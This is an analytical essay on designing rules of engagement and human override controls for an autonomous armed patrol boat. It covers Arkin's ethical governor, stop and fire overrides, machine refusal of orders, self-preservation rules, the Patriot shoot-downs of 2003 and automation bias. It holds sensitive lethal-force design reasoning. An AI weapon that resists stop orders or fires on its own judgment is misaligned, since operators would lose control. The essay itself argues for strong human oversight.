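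Stamper and Leys measure proportionality differently. Leys compares the response with the attack, so killing three people to save one empty boat looks plainly excessive. Stamper compares the response with the remaining threat, including what the attackers might do next, which is why she thinks Trump's remark about the drone was a legal mistake. But if the small craft threatens only one empty boat, the remaining threat is small and her measure gives much the same answer. The two measures give different answers mainly when the attack is part of a larger one, and then people are often in danger too.

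Even Stamper wants narrow limits. She would let a state count repeated attacks together, but she wouldn't let it strike first merely to protect an uncrewed craft, unless it acts on the spot against an attack about to land. Her easiest example is a craft shooting down an incoming missile, an act that kills nobody.

A state may therefore have a right to respond with force to some attacks on its uncrewed craft, but that is a poor reason to let the boat kill to protect itself. The state keeps that right even if the boat sinks without firing. The government can still protest, demand payment or, after a series of attacks, consider force. It can't wait indefinitely, because a late response looks like revenge. Critics of the Soleimani strike made this objection because the United States had lost the Global Hawk six months earlier.

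### A graduated rule for the patrol boat

The following rule assumes peacetime. The distances are illustrative, and the boat should skip any step it has no time for.

| Step | Nobody behind the boat | Crewed ship 1,000 m behind the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | From 2,000 m | From 2,000 m, and alert the ship |
| Evade | Sidestep at 1,600 m | Only while staying between the craft and the ship |
| Withdraw | At about 1,200 m, if the craft follows | The ship withdraws and the boat covers it |
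| Non-lethal means | If the craft catches up | As soon as the craft is in range |
| Disabling fire | Only if nobody is aboard the craft | On a hostile act or hostile intent towards the ship |
| Accept loss | Whenever people may be aboard the craft | If it keeps the craft away from the ship |

A warning by radio, horn and lights takes almost no effort and gives a fishing crew the chance to turn away. It can also work on an uncrewed craft that has a remote operator. Japan decided in 2013 to warn foreign drones before shooting them down, and Deeks and Anderson report that its government believed the cameras on Chinese drones could detect the warnings. But a crew that doesn't respond isn't necessarily hostile, because they may have their radio off or not understand the language. Warning shots are riskier, since the people in the craft may take them for an attack, as the B-59's crew did with the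 depth charges, so a boat with no one aboard shouldn't fire them just to protect itself.

Evasion is useful mainly as a test of the small craft's intent. Suppose the patrol boat is as fast as the Corsair, a U.S. sea drone with a top speed of 35 knots, or about 18 m/s. If the boat drives across the craft's path for 20 seconds, it ends up 360 m to one side (ignoring acceleration time), while the craft comes 400 m closer. A crew on the way home will probably carry straight on, so turning to follow is much better evidence of intent than speed alone, although a coastguard or somebody curious might also follow. The boat should avoid turning so sharply that it causes a collision.

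Withdrawing gives the operator far more time. If the craft is 1,200 m away and approaching at 20 m/s, it reaches a stationary boat in 60 seconds. If the boat runs directly away at 18 m/s, the gap shrinks at only 2 m/s and the craft needs 600 seconds to catch up. The operator can use those ten minutes to look at the camera pictures or call for help. The boat ends up almost 11 km from its station, however. In peacetime that is usually just a nuisance, and a commander who can't tolerate it should send a crewed vessel too.

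Non-lethal means include water cannon, loud noise, and lines that foul a propeller. They work better while the boat is withdrawing, because the approaching craft then takes 50 seconds to cover the last 100 m instead of five. They may stop a reckless crew but not a determined attacker, and they can still injure people or sink a small boat. According to the SPIL Mumbai article, even a water cannon would entitle the other state to respond with weapons if it caused serious injury or significant damage. The boat should use the mildest means first and stop if the craft turns away.

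Disabling fire, which is aimed at the engine or steering, can stop an attacker without killing anyone. But on a small open boat the helmsman may be sitting next to the engine, and both vessels are moving. A hit may also set off any explosives aboard. Designers should therefore treat disabling fire as lethal force whenever people may be aboard, which rules it out if only the patrol boat is in danger.

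But the small craft may have nobody aboard. The Hindustan Times reports that in July 2026 the United States used armed sea drones in combat for the first time, sending three Corsairs against an Iranian naval base, and that Ukraine has sunk Russian ships with explosive boats that cost about $300,000 each. If the patrol boat has good evidence that the craft is empty and attacking, disabling fire is much easier to justify. It's still force against somebody's property, so the boat should try the earlier steps first. It should also presume that people are aboard until it has evidence that they aren't, because a cabin could easily hide a crew from the camera. The boat should fire on an incoming missile or torpedo at once if the shot won't endanger bystanders.

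When all this fails and people may be aboard the attacking craft, the boat should accept its own loss, send its last recordings ashore and wipe its secret data. Militaries already buy some craft expecting to lose a few. *Caught in the Undertow* (Baker, 2025) notes that they call this quality "attritability". An adversary could exploit this rule by putting one person in every attacking craft, which is a reason to give an expensive boat an escort. Shooting is also dangerous. Baker warns that states can misjudge how an opponent will respond to low-level aggression, so that a minor clash escalates unexpectedly.

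### When a crewed ship is behind the boat

When a crewed ship is behind the boat, the legal ground for using force changes from defending property to defending people. The boat should no longer withdraw, because that would leave the ship exposed. The ship should move instead. When the boat first detects the craft, it is 3,000 m from the ship and would take 150 seconds to reach it. If the ship can head directly away at 10 m/s, that time doubles to 300 seconds. The ship's movement also gives the boat another way to test the craft's intent, since an attacker has to change course to follow the ship.

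The boat may then fire to protect the ship's crew if the craft shows hostile intent towards them and milder measures have failed or would come too late. Warning shots and disabling fire become reasonable. If disabling fire doesn't stop the craft, the case for lethal force is much the same as it would be for sailors firing from the ship's deck.

Designers shouldn't leave this decision to the earlier threshold calculation alone. Suppose they weigh the deaths of the ship's crew ten times as heavily as the deaths of the people in the small craft, whether those people are hostile or innocent. Firing then has the lower expected harm once the probability of an attack exceeds 10%. A boat that followed this rule would fire on a craft even when the chance that it was harmless was almost 90%. The tests of hostile intent and necessity have to come first, and the calculation can only add a reason to hold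 fire.

The patrol boat can also block the craft with its own hull, which sailors would rarely choose to do. If the craft carries a single explosive charge and hits the patrol boat 1,000 m from the ship, the ship's crew will probably be unharmed, and the patrol boat won't have fired on anybody. Blocking might fail against a more agile craft, and it works only once, so the boat would need permission to fire if several attackers came together. Against a lone craft whose intentions are still unclear, the boat should try to block before it shoots, as long as it would still have time to fire if the craft got past.

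## Which orders may override the weapon, and who may give them

The patrol boat's rules will sometimes lead to the wrong decision. Its software may mistake a fishing crew for attackers, or hold fire on a craft that the operator knows from a coastguard report to be full of explosives. An override lets a person correct such decisions, but also reverse correct ones.

The 2009 design by Arkin and colleagues specifies what people must do before each kind of order takes effect. Its two main parts are the governor, which determines whether the weapon may fire, and a "responsibility advisor", which interacts with the humans.

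### How the governor reaches its answer

The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe its checks, which run in this order once a person has authorised lethal force for the mission:

1. The software must have identified the target with enough certainty. If it hasn't, the robot can try to get a better view.
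2. No prohibition may apply. Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a single one blocks the attack.
3. At least one obligation must apply, which means that the rules of engagement for this mission require the attack.
4. The expected harm to civilians must be proportionate to the military need. If no way of attacking meets this test, the governor blocks the attack.

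Requiring an obligation is stricter than the law, which lets soldiers attack a lawful target but seldom requires them to. The stricter rule suits the patrol boat well. The only obligation in the boat's peacetime rules might be to stop a craft that shows hostile intent towards a crewed ship. If no crewed ship were nearby, that obligation wouldn't apply, so the boat couldn't fire on a crewed craft just to save itself.

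The governor repeats its checks whenever the control software proposes an action, so its answer can change from one second to the next.

Before the mission, the operator logs in to the responsibility advisor with a name, military ID number and date of last training, and picks a mission that a superior has already approved. The advisor shows each obligation in plain language, with news reports of similar cases, followed by any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. The operator accepts them one at a time, then types their name to take responsibility.

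In the small published test of this, an experimenter played an untrained user in two scenarios based on real events. In one, Taliban fighters had gathered in a cemetery, and the advisor correctly told the user that the rules required an attack on the fighters but prohibited one near cultural property. The right warnings appeared, but the experiment didn't measure whether warnings change what people do or test an override during a mission.

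### One person to stop, two to release

Arkin told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the stop override is "like a big red button". A single operator can press it at any time without asking anyone. The advisor also lists the obligations that the operator is neglecting, but the weapon stops whether or not the operator has read them.

A fire override takes much more work. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, must each send a separate coded message, in the right order. Neither message may originate in the weapon, so a software fault cannot release the weapon. The advisor shows the operator every prohibition that the attack would break, with the reasons and, on request, the relevant law. The operator must tick each one, and the override lifts only those ticked. If the attack still breaks a limit when the operator fires, a warning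 appears and the operator must pull the trigger again.

The system also reports the override at once to lawyers in the U.S. military and to "International Authorities". Arkin hopes this will discourage illegal attacks. It probably would, but few navies seem likely to send foreign officials live evidence of a possible war crime. In the magazine interview, the message goes only to military lawyers.

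The main reason to treat the two orders differently is that the operator can cancel a mistaken stop, but nobody can undo a mistaken killing. Requiring two people to agree makes a mistaken killing less likely, but it also makes a needed stop less likely. Suppose two people are watching the small craft, and each independently has an 80% chance of noticing that it is about to fire on a fishing crew. The chance of a stop is 96% if either person can order it, but only 64% if both must agree.

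The second person in a fire override is there to block mistakes. If each person wrongly approves one attack in 100, and their errors are independent, both will approve a wrong attack only once in 10,000. But their errors won't be independent when both look at the same camera picture. If the second person accepts half of the first person's mistakes, the rate is one in 200. Rank makes this worse, because an operator may find it hard to refuse a superior who wants to fire. An officer on the crewed ship who can see the craft directly may therefore be a better second person than the operator's superior. The boat may also not have time to wait for a second authorisation.

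Arkin and his co-authors adapted their two-message rule from a 2007 draft of U.S. safety precepts for uncrewed systems. The list of precepts in the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) has no such rule. It calls for consent before a weapon fires, either from a human or from a "control entity" under criteria the operator has set or checked. The guide allows the control entity to be software, so the precepts don't settle how many people a fire override needs.

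### A stop that turns into permission

The 2009 design combines an override with the governor's output through an exclusive OR, so the override reverses that output. If an override used to stop the boat from firing is still on when the governor's output changes from permitting fire to forbidding it, the boat can fire.

A safer rule uses separate signals. Let *G* be true when the governor permits fire, *R* when a valid fire override (a release) is active, and *S* when a stop is active. The weapon can fire only if

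(*G* or *R*) and not *S*.

The first four rows below reproduce the logic of the 2009 design. The last two show what happens if the governor's output changes after the operator has sent an order.

| Governor's answer now | Operator's order | Exclusive OR | Stop always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | None | Cannot fire | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Fire override | Can fire | Can fire |
| May fire | None | Can fire | Can fire |
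| May fire | Stop | Cannot fire | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire (was "may fire") | Stop, still on | **Can fire** | Cannot fire |
| May fire (was "do not fire") | Fire override, still on | **Cannot fire** | Can fire |

In the fifth row, the boat won't necessarily fire, because the control software still has to propose an attack. But if it does, nothing will stop the attack, even though the operator's decision and the governor's output are both against firing.

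The procedures in the 2009 paper wouldn't reliably prevent this. The two-person check applies when somebody asks for a fire override, and here nobody has asked. The warning and second trigger pull help only if a human is pulling the trigger, and no human is when the boat is operating autonomously.

The version in the paper's text is safer than the one in its table because the operator sets the permission to "false" instead of reversing it. If the software holds the permission at "false", the fault can't occur. But if the software sets it to "false" only once, the governor could set it back to "true" at its next check, cancelling the stop.

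The paper also lets the operator remove obligations as part of a stop. If the software removed all of them and also reversed the permission, the governor would find no obligation and return "do not fire". The software would then reverse that result to "fire", so the stop would fail even if the craft did nothing.

Separate signals don't remove every hazard. Suppose two people give the boat a fire override, then the operator stops it and cancels the stop a minute later. If the override is still active, cancelling the stop lets the boat attack. A stop should therefore erase any earlier fire override. The stop should also stay on until a person cancels it, while a fire override should cover one target and expire quickly.

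The Department of Defense recommends preventing hazardous changes between modes and keeping safety-critical software separate from the rest. For the patrol boat, this means putting the stop rule in a small program of its own, between the governor and the gun. Three yes-or-no signals have only eight combinations and 56 possible changes between them, so engineers can test them all.

### Whether to allow fire overrides at all

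Arkin and his co-authors weren't sure that their fire override should exist. They wrote that "it may be wise to omit it entirely", so that operators can't use it to break the law of war and the system "can only err on the side of not firing". Omitting it would prevent a rogue officer from misusing it or an enemy from forging an override order. But the system could still err by firing, because the governor can permit an attack by mistake.

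Whether anyone should be able to lift a limit depends on why the boat is holding fire.

| Why the boat won't fire | Example | What a person can properly do |
|---|---|---|
| The law forbids the attack | The crew has surrendered | Nothing, since nobody can authorise the attack |
| The rules of engagement or mission parameters forbid it | The craft is outside the patrol area | Ask whoever set the limit to change it |
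| The software has misread the facts | It classes an empty explosive boat as crewed | Correct the fact and run the checks again |

A general fire override treats these cases alike, which is its main weakness.

#### Walzer's emergency

The argument for letting people override even the laws of war comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer considers whether a state facing an "imminent catastrophe" may violate those laws. In the passage Arkin and colleagues quote, he holds that the victims' rights are "still standing at the very moment they are overridden". A leader who overrides them may have no real choice, but still bears the guilt. The 2009 paper concludes that a robot should follow the law whatever the consequences, and that any decision to break it must be left to humans.

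Even if Walzer is right, this is a poor argument for a fire override on a patrol boat. His emergency is a threat as grave as a whole nation's defeat by a murderous enemy, which the loss of one ship is not, and a statesman or senior commander decides how to respond. A government facing a threat that grave would probably have days or months to decide, and could use weapons that people fire directly. International humanitarian law also has no general exception for emergencies, so a navy that built such an exception into its software would be planning to break the law.

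#### When the machine is wrong

A better argument for allowing overrides is that the weapon may refuse an order by mistake. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner admitted that accurate target discrimination was beyond the state of the art in most situations. Recognition software has improved a great deal since then, but an armed boat can still mistake a dummy at a target's helm for a person and refuse to fire.

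A fire override's usefulness depends on how common attacks are. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose the boat is guarding a ship, and its software wrongly holds fire on 5% of attackers and wrongly permits fire on 1% of harmless craft. Suppose also that operators wrongly override 1% of the software's correct refusals to fire.

| Per 10,000 approaching craft | Peacetime, 1% are attackers | War zone, 50% are attackers |
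|---|---|---|
| Boat wrongly holds fire on an attacker | 5 | 250 |
| Boat wrongly permits fire on a harmless craft | 99 | 50 |
| Operators wrongly override a correct refusal | 98 | 50 |

In peacetime, operators would attack 98 harmless craft to stop at most five attackers. A second person who blocked nine in ten of these mistakes would cut the 98 to about ten, still twice the number of attackers. There would also be 99 chances to use the stop override well. In the war zone, the fire override could do more good than harm, even without a second person.

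The operator can correct many wrong refusals without a general override. If the coastguard confirms that the craft is empty, two people could enter that fact and let the governor repeat its checks, with every prohibition still in force. Somebody determined to fire could enter false information, so a correction needs the same two authorisations and the same report as a fire override. A correction is still safer than a general override, because changing the record of who is aboard doesn't switch off the rule against attacking near a hospital ship.

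#### When an enemy exploits refusals

An enemy who knows which signs stop a weapon from attacking can fake them. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a simpler restraint than Arkin's governor. Their weapon would abandon a human-ordered attack if it unexpectedly detected a protected symbol, a protected site or a signal of surrender. They acknowledge that combatants might paint a red cross on something to protect it from attack.

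They answer that this is illegal and that the Red Cross could help to identify false markings. The weapon would also react only to unexpected protected objects, since humans would have considered the known ones when they chose the target. These are good answers for a building, which stays in place while somebody contacts the Red Cross, but weaker ones for a boat that was painted that morning and is now approaching at 20 m/s.

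Galliott and Scholz also discuss images that deceive software but not people. One group of researchers altered stop signs so that software read them as 45 mph speed limits, but another group found that a different kind of software still recognised the altered signs every time. An attacker might try to make a red cross that only the weapon can see, in which case the operator would be right to correct the boat. Someone could also disguise a real red cross so that the weapon misses it, which the operator could remedy by ordering the boat to stop.

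In peacetime, an enemy who exploits refusals usually gains only an uncrewed boat. If a crewed ship is behind it, that ship's crew can fire their own weapons and take responsibility. A patrol boat on peacetime duty should therefore have a way to correct facts but no general fire override. The argument for an override is stronger in war, but even then it should apply only to the rules of engagement and the mission parameters, never to the law.

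### Refusing an unlawful order

Arkin and colleagues ask whether an autonomous weapon has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and answer with "an unequivocal yes". They reason that soldiers are obliged to obey only lawful orders. The comparison with soldiers is imperfect because a weapon has no rights or duties and can't be court-martialled. In practice, refusal means the designers have written software to block certain attacks even when someone orders them.

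Lin and colleagues describe a case in which a commander orders a robot to attack a house that shelters insurgents, but the robot's sensors detect many children inside and its software blocks the attack. They ask whether the robot should prevail because it may have better information, or the commander because the order seems legitimate.

Most such cases should involve little conflict. The officer didn't know about the children, so the weapon should hold fire and show the officer what it has detected. Many officers would then withdraw the order. If the officer thinks the sensors are wrong, the dispute is about a fact, and a second person can look at the evidence. If the officer accepts that the children are there and still wants to attack, a human commander with legal advice should decide whether the attack would be proportionate, and the weapon should hold fire until then.

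Lin and colleagues also worry that robots refusing orders may encourage soldiers to do so more often. That could damage discipline, but a soldier who refuses to bomb a house full of children may well be doing what the law requires.

*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports a survey by Arkin's laboratory in which 59% of participants thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it "finds unethical". U.S. participants were less likely than others to agree. Arkin infers that some people may care more about a robot's ethical behaviour than about human control over it.

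Designers shouldn't follow this result too literally, because "unethical" is much broader than "unlawful" and the result doesn't distinguish orders to attack from orders to stop. Being able to refuse orders to attack makes a weapon safer, but people can't control a weapon that can refuse orders to stop, so the software should be able to block only orders to use force.

It also makes sense to treat law and ethics differently. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues do something like this when they score weapons in simulation before deployment. A legal score of 0 means the proposed use is illegal and 1 means it meets the legal minimum, while optional letters mark ethical abilities beyond what the law requires. Their examples of ethical concerns include child soldiers, whom it may be legal to attack even though a better course is available. On the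 patrol boat, a clear legal violation should block the attack, while such an ethical concern should produce a warning and a request for a human decision.

The remaining difficulty is how much law to put into the software. Galliott and Scholz want a short, fixed list of things to avoid, because software that interprets the whole law of war has more chances to make a fatal error. A short list is easier to test, but it wouldn't protect a fishing crew, who carry no red cross and have no reason to surrender if nobody has threatened them. The boat's software needs both the list and a presumption that an unidentified craft is civilian.

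### Who answers for the result

Recording who gave an order helps to establish responsibility, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some weapons do. In his view, a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for each death. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and considers who might be to blame.

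The programmers aren't responsible for a wrong target if they warned the buyer that the weapon might choose one, or if it has learned from experience in ways they couldn't predict. Blaming the commander is unfair if the machine itself chose the target. Blaming the machine is pointless, because punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but can't bear full responsibility themselves. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

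Arkin and colleagues reply that people can explicitly accept responsibility at several levels. Whoever writes the rules of engagement is responsible for the rules, and whoever translates them into software is responsible for the translation. The commander is responsible for authorising the mission, and the operator for any override. Their design also excludes learning during a mission and stores the rules in a form that people can read, so the operator can know what the weapon will take into account.

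In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke similarly argues that the military chain of command can solve the problem. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) go further and deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question about these weapons.

The reply works fairly well for the patrol boat, whose rules are fixed. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, its commander may be responsible for what it does, as an artillery commander is for a stray shell. The reply works less well for a weapon that has learned its behaviour from data, since a list of readable rules doesn't explain why the software mistook a fishing net for a weapon. Having the operator type their name doesn't explain the error either. If the operator had no real chance to notice it, the typed name only makes it easier to punish the wrong person, which is the injustice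 Sparrow describes.

The override used makes a large difference:

- After a fire override, two named people have chosen the attack and seen which limits it breaks. They are responsible, unless the system misinformed them.
- If the boat attacks by itself and nobody stops it, the operator is responsible only if they had a fair chance to see the mistake and act. Otherwise responsibility moves up to the commander who sent the boat and the people who designed and approved it.
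- If the boat wrongly refuses to fire and sailors die, the attackers are the first to blame. The commander may also be at fault for relying on a boat that could refuse, and the designers for careless work.

Sparrow concedes that requiring human approval for every attack would avoid the accountability problem he raises in the short to medium term, but he expects faster combat and vulnerable radio links to push humans out of the decision. The German research institute GIGA (2026) describes accountability for autonomous weapons already in use as "murky", spread across programmers, commanders and manufacturers.

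### Ordering the boat to stay and be lost

Overriding the weapon's self-preservation rule raises fewer problems of this kind, because losing the empty boat needn't hurt anybody. Arkin and his co-authors argue that designers should rank civilian lives above a robot's existence, but they don't say who may order a robot to accept its own loss.

If people are in danger, a single operator should be able to override the weapon's self-preservation. An operator who sees the small craft heading for a crewed ship should be able to order the patrol boat to stay between them, without asking anyone to approve the loss of the boat. If the override would only continue the mission, such as watching an empty stretch of water, the decision should belong to the commander who sent the boat and knows what it is worth. The commander can decide in advance, in the mission parameters, and can also name cases in which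 the operator should ask first, such as when the boat carries secret equipment.

The boat should check the source of an order to stay more strictly than the source of a stop, because an enemy who forges an order to stay can keep the boat in place and capture it, while a forged stop can disarm it. If the boat isn't sure that a stop is genuine, it should hold fire while it checks. If it isn't sure about an order to stay, it should follow its normal rules.

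An order to stay must not loosen the rules on firing, even though it prevents the boat from escaping. If the boat may use force to protect itself only when it can't escape, the software should check whether it could escape if its own side allowed it to. If it could, the order to stay gives it no additional permission to fire.

### Which rule wins

The boat needs a fixed order of precedence for cases in which these rules conflict:

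1. An active stop blocks every attack.
2. A legal prohibition blocks an attack, no matter who orders it.
3. The rules of engagement and mission parameters block an attack unless somebody with the authority to change them does so.
4. An order to stay overrides the boat's own rules for withdrawing.
5. Without such an order, the commander's settings decide when the boat leaves its station to save itself.
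6. Self-preservation decides whatever is left, such as which way to turn.

Suppose the operator has ordered the boat to stay between the small craft and the ship. The craft keeps coming, and the governor permits fire to protect the ship's crew. The operator sees children on the craft's deck and presses stop. The boat must hold fire but remain in the craft's path, because a stop cancels the attack but leaves the order to stay in force. The boat can still sound its horn, but it may be lost.

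A stop order must leave the boat's engine and steering working. The Department of Defense asks for an abort function that puts the system into a "safe state", and notes that what counts as safe depends on what the system is doing. A boat without power is safe in harbour, but in a shipping lane it is a hazard and can no longer protect the ship. The stop order must also forbid ramming as well as gunfire, because ramming a small craft can kill the people in it. The boat may hold its position in the craft's path, but it must not turn to hit the craft.

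The hardest case for this ranking is a mistaken stop. If the children are dummies and the craft is carrying explosives, the operator's error could kill sailors whom the boat might have saved. The boat should still obey a stop when its software estimates that people will almost certainly die otherwise, because that estimate can be wrong, and a stop matters most when it is. The ship's crew should keep the means to defend themselves. The operator should be able to cancel a stop without anyone else's approval, because this only returns the decision to the governor. If the ship's captain has also sent a stop, the boat should hold fire until both have cancelled.

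## Giving the operator enough time and information to intervene

An operator with the authority to stop the patrol boat also needs enough information to see that a stop is needed, and enough time for the order to reach the boat before it fires. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, describe a weapon whose operator can veto an attack but has very little time to do so, and ask whether a human really controls it. They also quote a U.S. delegation to the GGE, which argued that an operator who approves strikes by reflex exercises little, if any, judgment.

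*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the think tank CNAS, makes the same point about self-driving cars. A brake and steering wheel are useful to an attentive person in a slow car, but in dense traffic at highway speed they may offer only "the illusion of control". The patrol boat's encounter is only just slow enough for a person to intervene.

### Counting the seconds

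Six things have to happen before a stop takes effect:

1. The boat reports that it may attack the craft.
2. The report reaches the operator.
3. The operator notices it and works out what is happening.
4. The operator decides what to do.
5. The operator presses stop.
6. The order reaches the boat, which checks that it is genuine and holds fire.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the radio link and the boat's check take 5 seconds in total, and that the operator needs 25 seconds to understand the situation and 10 to decide and press the button. The alert would then have to come at least 40 seconds ahead for the operator to intervene in time.

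| | Alert at 1,200 m | Alert at 600 m |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the craft reaches the boat | 60 s | 30 s |
| Link delay, both ways | 5 s | 5 s |
| Understanding | 25 s | 25 s |
| Deciding and acting | 10 s | 10 s |
| Time left over | 20 s | 10 s too late |

A fire override also needs a second person's authorisation. If that takes 20 seconds, it uses up the whole margin in the first case.

The table counts down to the moment when the craft reaches the boat, which is too generous for a stop, because a stop has to arrive before the boat fires. If the boat's rules let it fire at 400 m, an alert at 1,200 m leaves only 40 seconds, exactly what the operator needs. Designers should therefore work backwards from the firing distance:

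alert distance = firing distance + speed × (time needed + margin)

With a 20-second margin, the alert has to come at 400 + 20 × 60 = 1,600 m. For a craft doing 30 m/s, it has to come at 400 + 30 × 60 = 2,200 m, which is beyond the range at which the boat first detected the craft in this example. Against a craft that fast, the boat would have to hold its fire until the craft was within 200 m, move away, or do without the margin.

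A margin matters because people sometimes take longer than average. If one alert in ten takes the operator 50 seconds to understand, the whole sequence takes 65 seconds in those cases. One stop in ten then comes too late, even if the alert comes at 1,200 m and the weapon doesn't fire before the craft arrives.

People can respond much faster than this. In April 1999 the crew of a U.S. aircraft was using a camera in a missile's nose to steer it towards a reported radar site in Serbia. As Scharre recounts, the picture cleared 12 seconds before impact and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field. But that officer was already watching a single weapon and guiding it by hand. The patrol boat's operator may have seen nothing unusual for six hours when the alert sounds. A navy should therefore measure the 25 seconds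 with real operators, late in a shift.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the U.S. Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft while under human supervision, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF's inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on its radar display indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at the battery. The system sent an electronic "friend or foe" query and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and it fired. The patrol boat's operator has roughly as long after an alert at 1,200 m.

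Scharre notes that the battery was in a mode that required human approval, so the crew had the authority to prevent the attack but lacked the information it needed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no wide picture of the airspace. The crew hadn't loaded one of the codes that coalition aircraft used to identify themselves, and the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, and it also matched a Tornado descending to land.

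The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional study, the aircraft was destroyed three minutes after it was classified.

The crew fired to protect its own battery. According to the Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board (2005), Patriot's only roles in that war were defence against ballistic missiles and self-defence against anti-radiation missiles. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the U.S. investigation found the crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules, without negligence. If trained soldiers who followed their rules could make this mistake to save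 themselves, it is hard to justify accepting the same risk to save an uncrewed boat.

There are conflicting accounts of the second shoot-down, of a U.S. Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, gives one in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the Tornado was shot down, units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, and didn't know or had forgotten that in automatic mode this amounted to an order to fire. There was no ballistic missile to intercept, and the interceptor's seeker picked up the F/A-18 instead.

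According to the official summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile, and each one's report made the others "increasingly confident". The command centre then ordered the launch. The summary, as reported there, doesn't mention a false track. The accounts also differ on discipline. Hawley says an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, whereas a military spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted.

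According to Hawley's account, the operators needed a display that made the firing mode obvious and a "prepare" command that couldn't fire anything. According to the official account, they needed a source of information that didn't share the radars' mistake. The patrol boat should have all three, since their expense is small compared with the harm of a wrongful attack.

### What the Army changed

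The Army had met a similar problem early in the 1991 Gulf War. Computers then directed Patriot's fire without a decision by the soldiers, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*. Stray signals from jamming equipment, airport radars and other sources produced false targets, and units later switched to a manual mode. Hawley says the Army still left that war with too much faith in the automatic mode. He wrote a paper warning about this in 1992, and a member of the 2003 investigating team later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

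After the second shoot-down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force. The Army added oversight to its engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it didn't lengthen training substantially, crews still moved on before they became experts, and similar mistakes occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

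The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over major actions, supported by new software, displays and training. It pointed out that Patriot's automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in Iraq there were nine missile engagements among some 41,000 friendly flights. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, there would have been about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of the alarms would have been wrong. A patrol boat near fishing grounds has the same problem in peacetime.

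### Why operators accept wrong advice

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's advice, and Army researchers diagnosed it in Patriot crews. Experiments suggest it depends a good deal on who receives the advice. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. (Its breakdown of the nine adds up to ten, so the counts are approximate.) Five of the nine tested paid online volunteers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three tested experts on realistic versions of their own work and found a much weaker effect. The four studies that found no bias also tested experts on suitable tasks.

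This is mildly encouraging for a navy, but Patriot crews were also trained people doing their own job with lives at stake. A strong incentive to check the machine may do little good if people have been trained not to.

The evidence on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation is mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology. It cites a 2008 experiment in which time pressure increased reliance and a 2022 experiment in which time pressure reduced it. It also describes a useful measure, the rate at which wrong advice makes people abandon a correct judgement. Suppose the software mistakes 100 fishing boats for attackers, and an operator working alone would recognise 80 of them as fishing boats. If the software's label changes the operator's mind in a tenth of those 80 cases, the operator recognises only 72, and eight more crews are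 in danger.

The closest experiment to the patrol boat's problem is probably *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares people from the U.S. Military Academy with the general public. After five practice rounds, participants classified ten partly or fully obscured aircraft as friendly or enemy, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. They received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst. The advice could be right or wrong, and came with high or low confidence.

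A navy could test its operators in much the same way, using camera pictures of small craft. But the test should rarely give wrong advice. An operator who gets wrong advice several times in ten rounds has good reason to be suspicious, whereas a boat's software may be right for months before it makes a serious mistake. Hawley warns that long periods of success make operators complacent.

Hawley also doubts that people can stay alert long enough. The general who asked for his investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and he is no longer sure what adequate training would be.

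### Limiting the damage before a stop works

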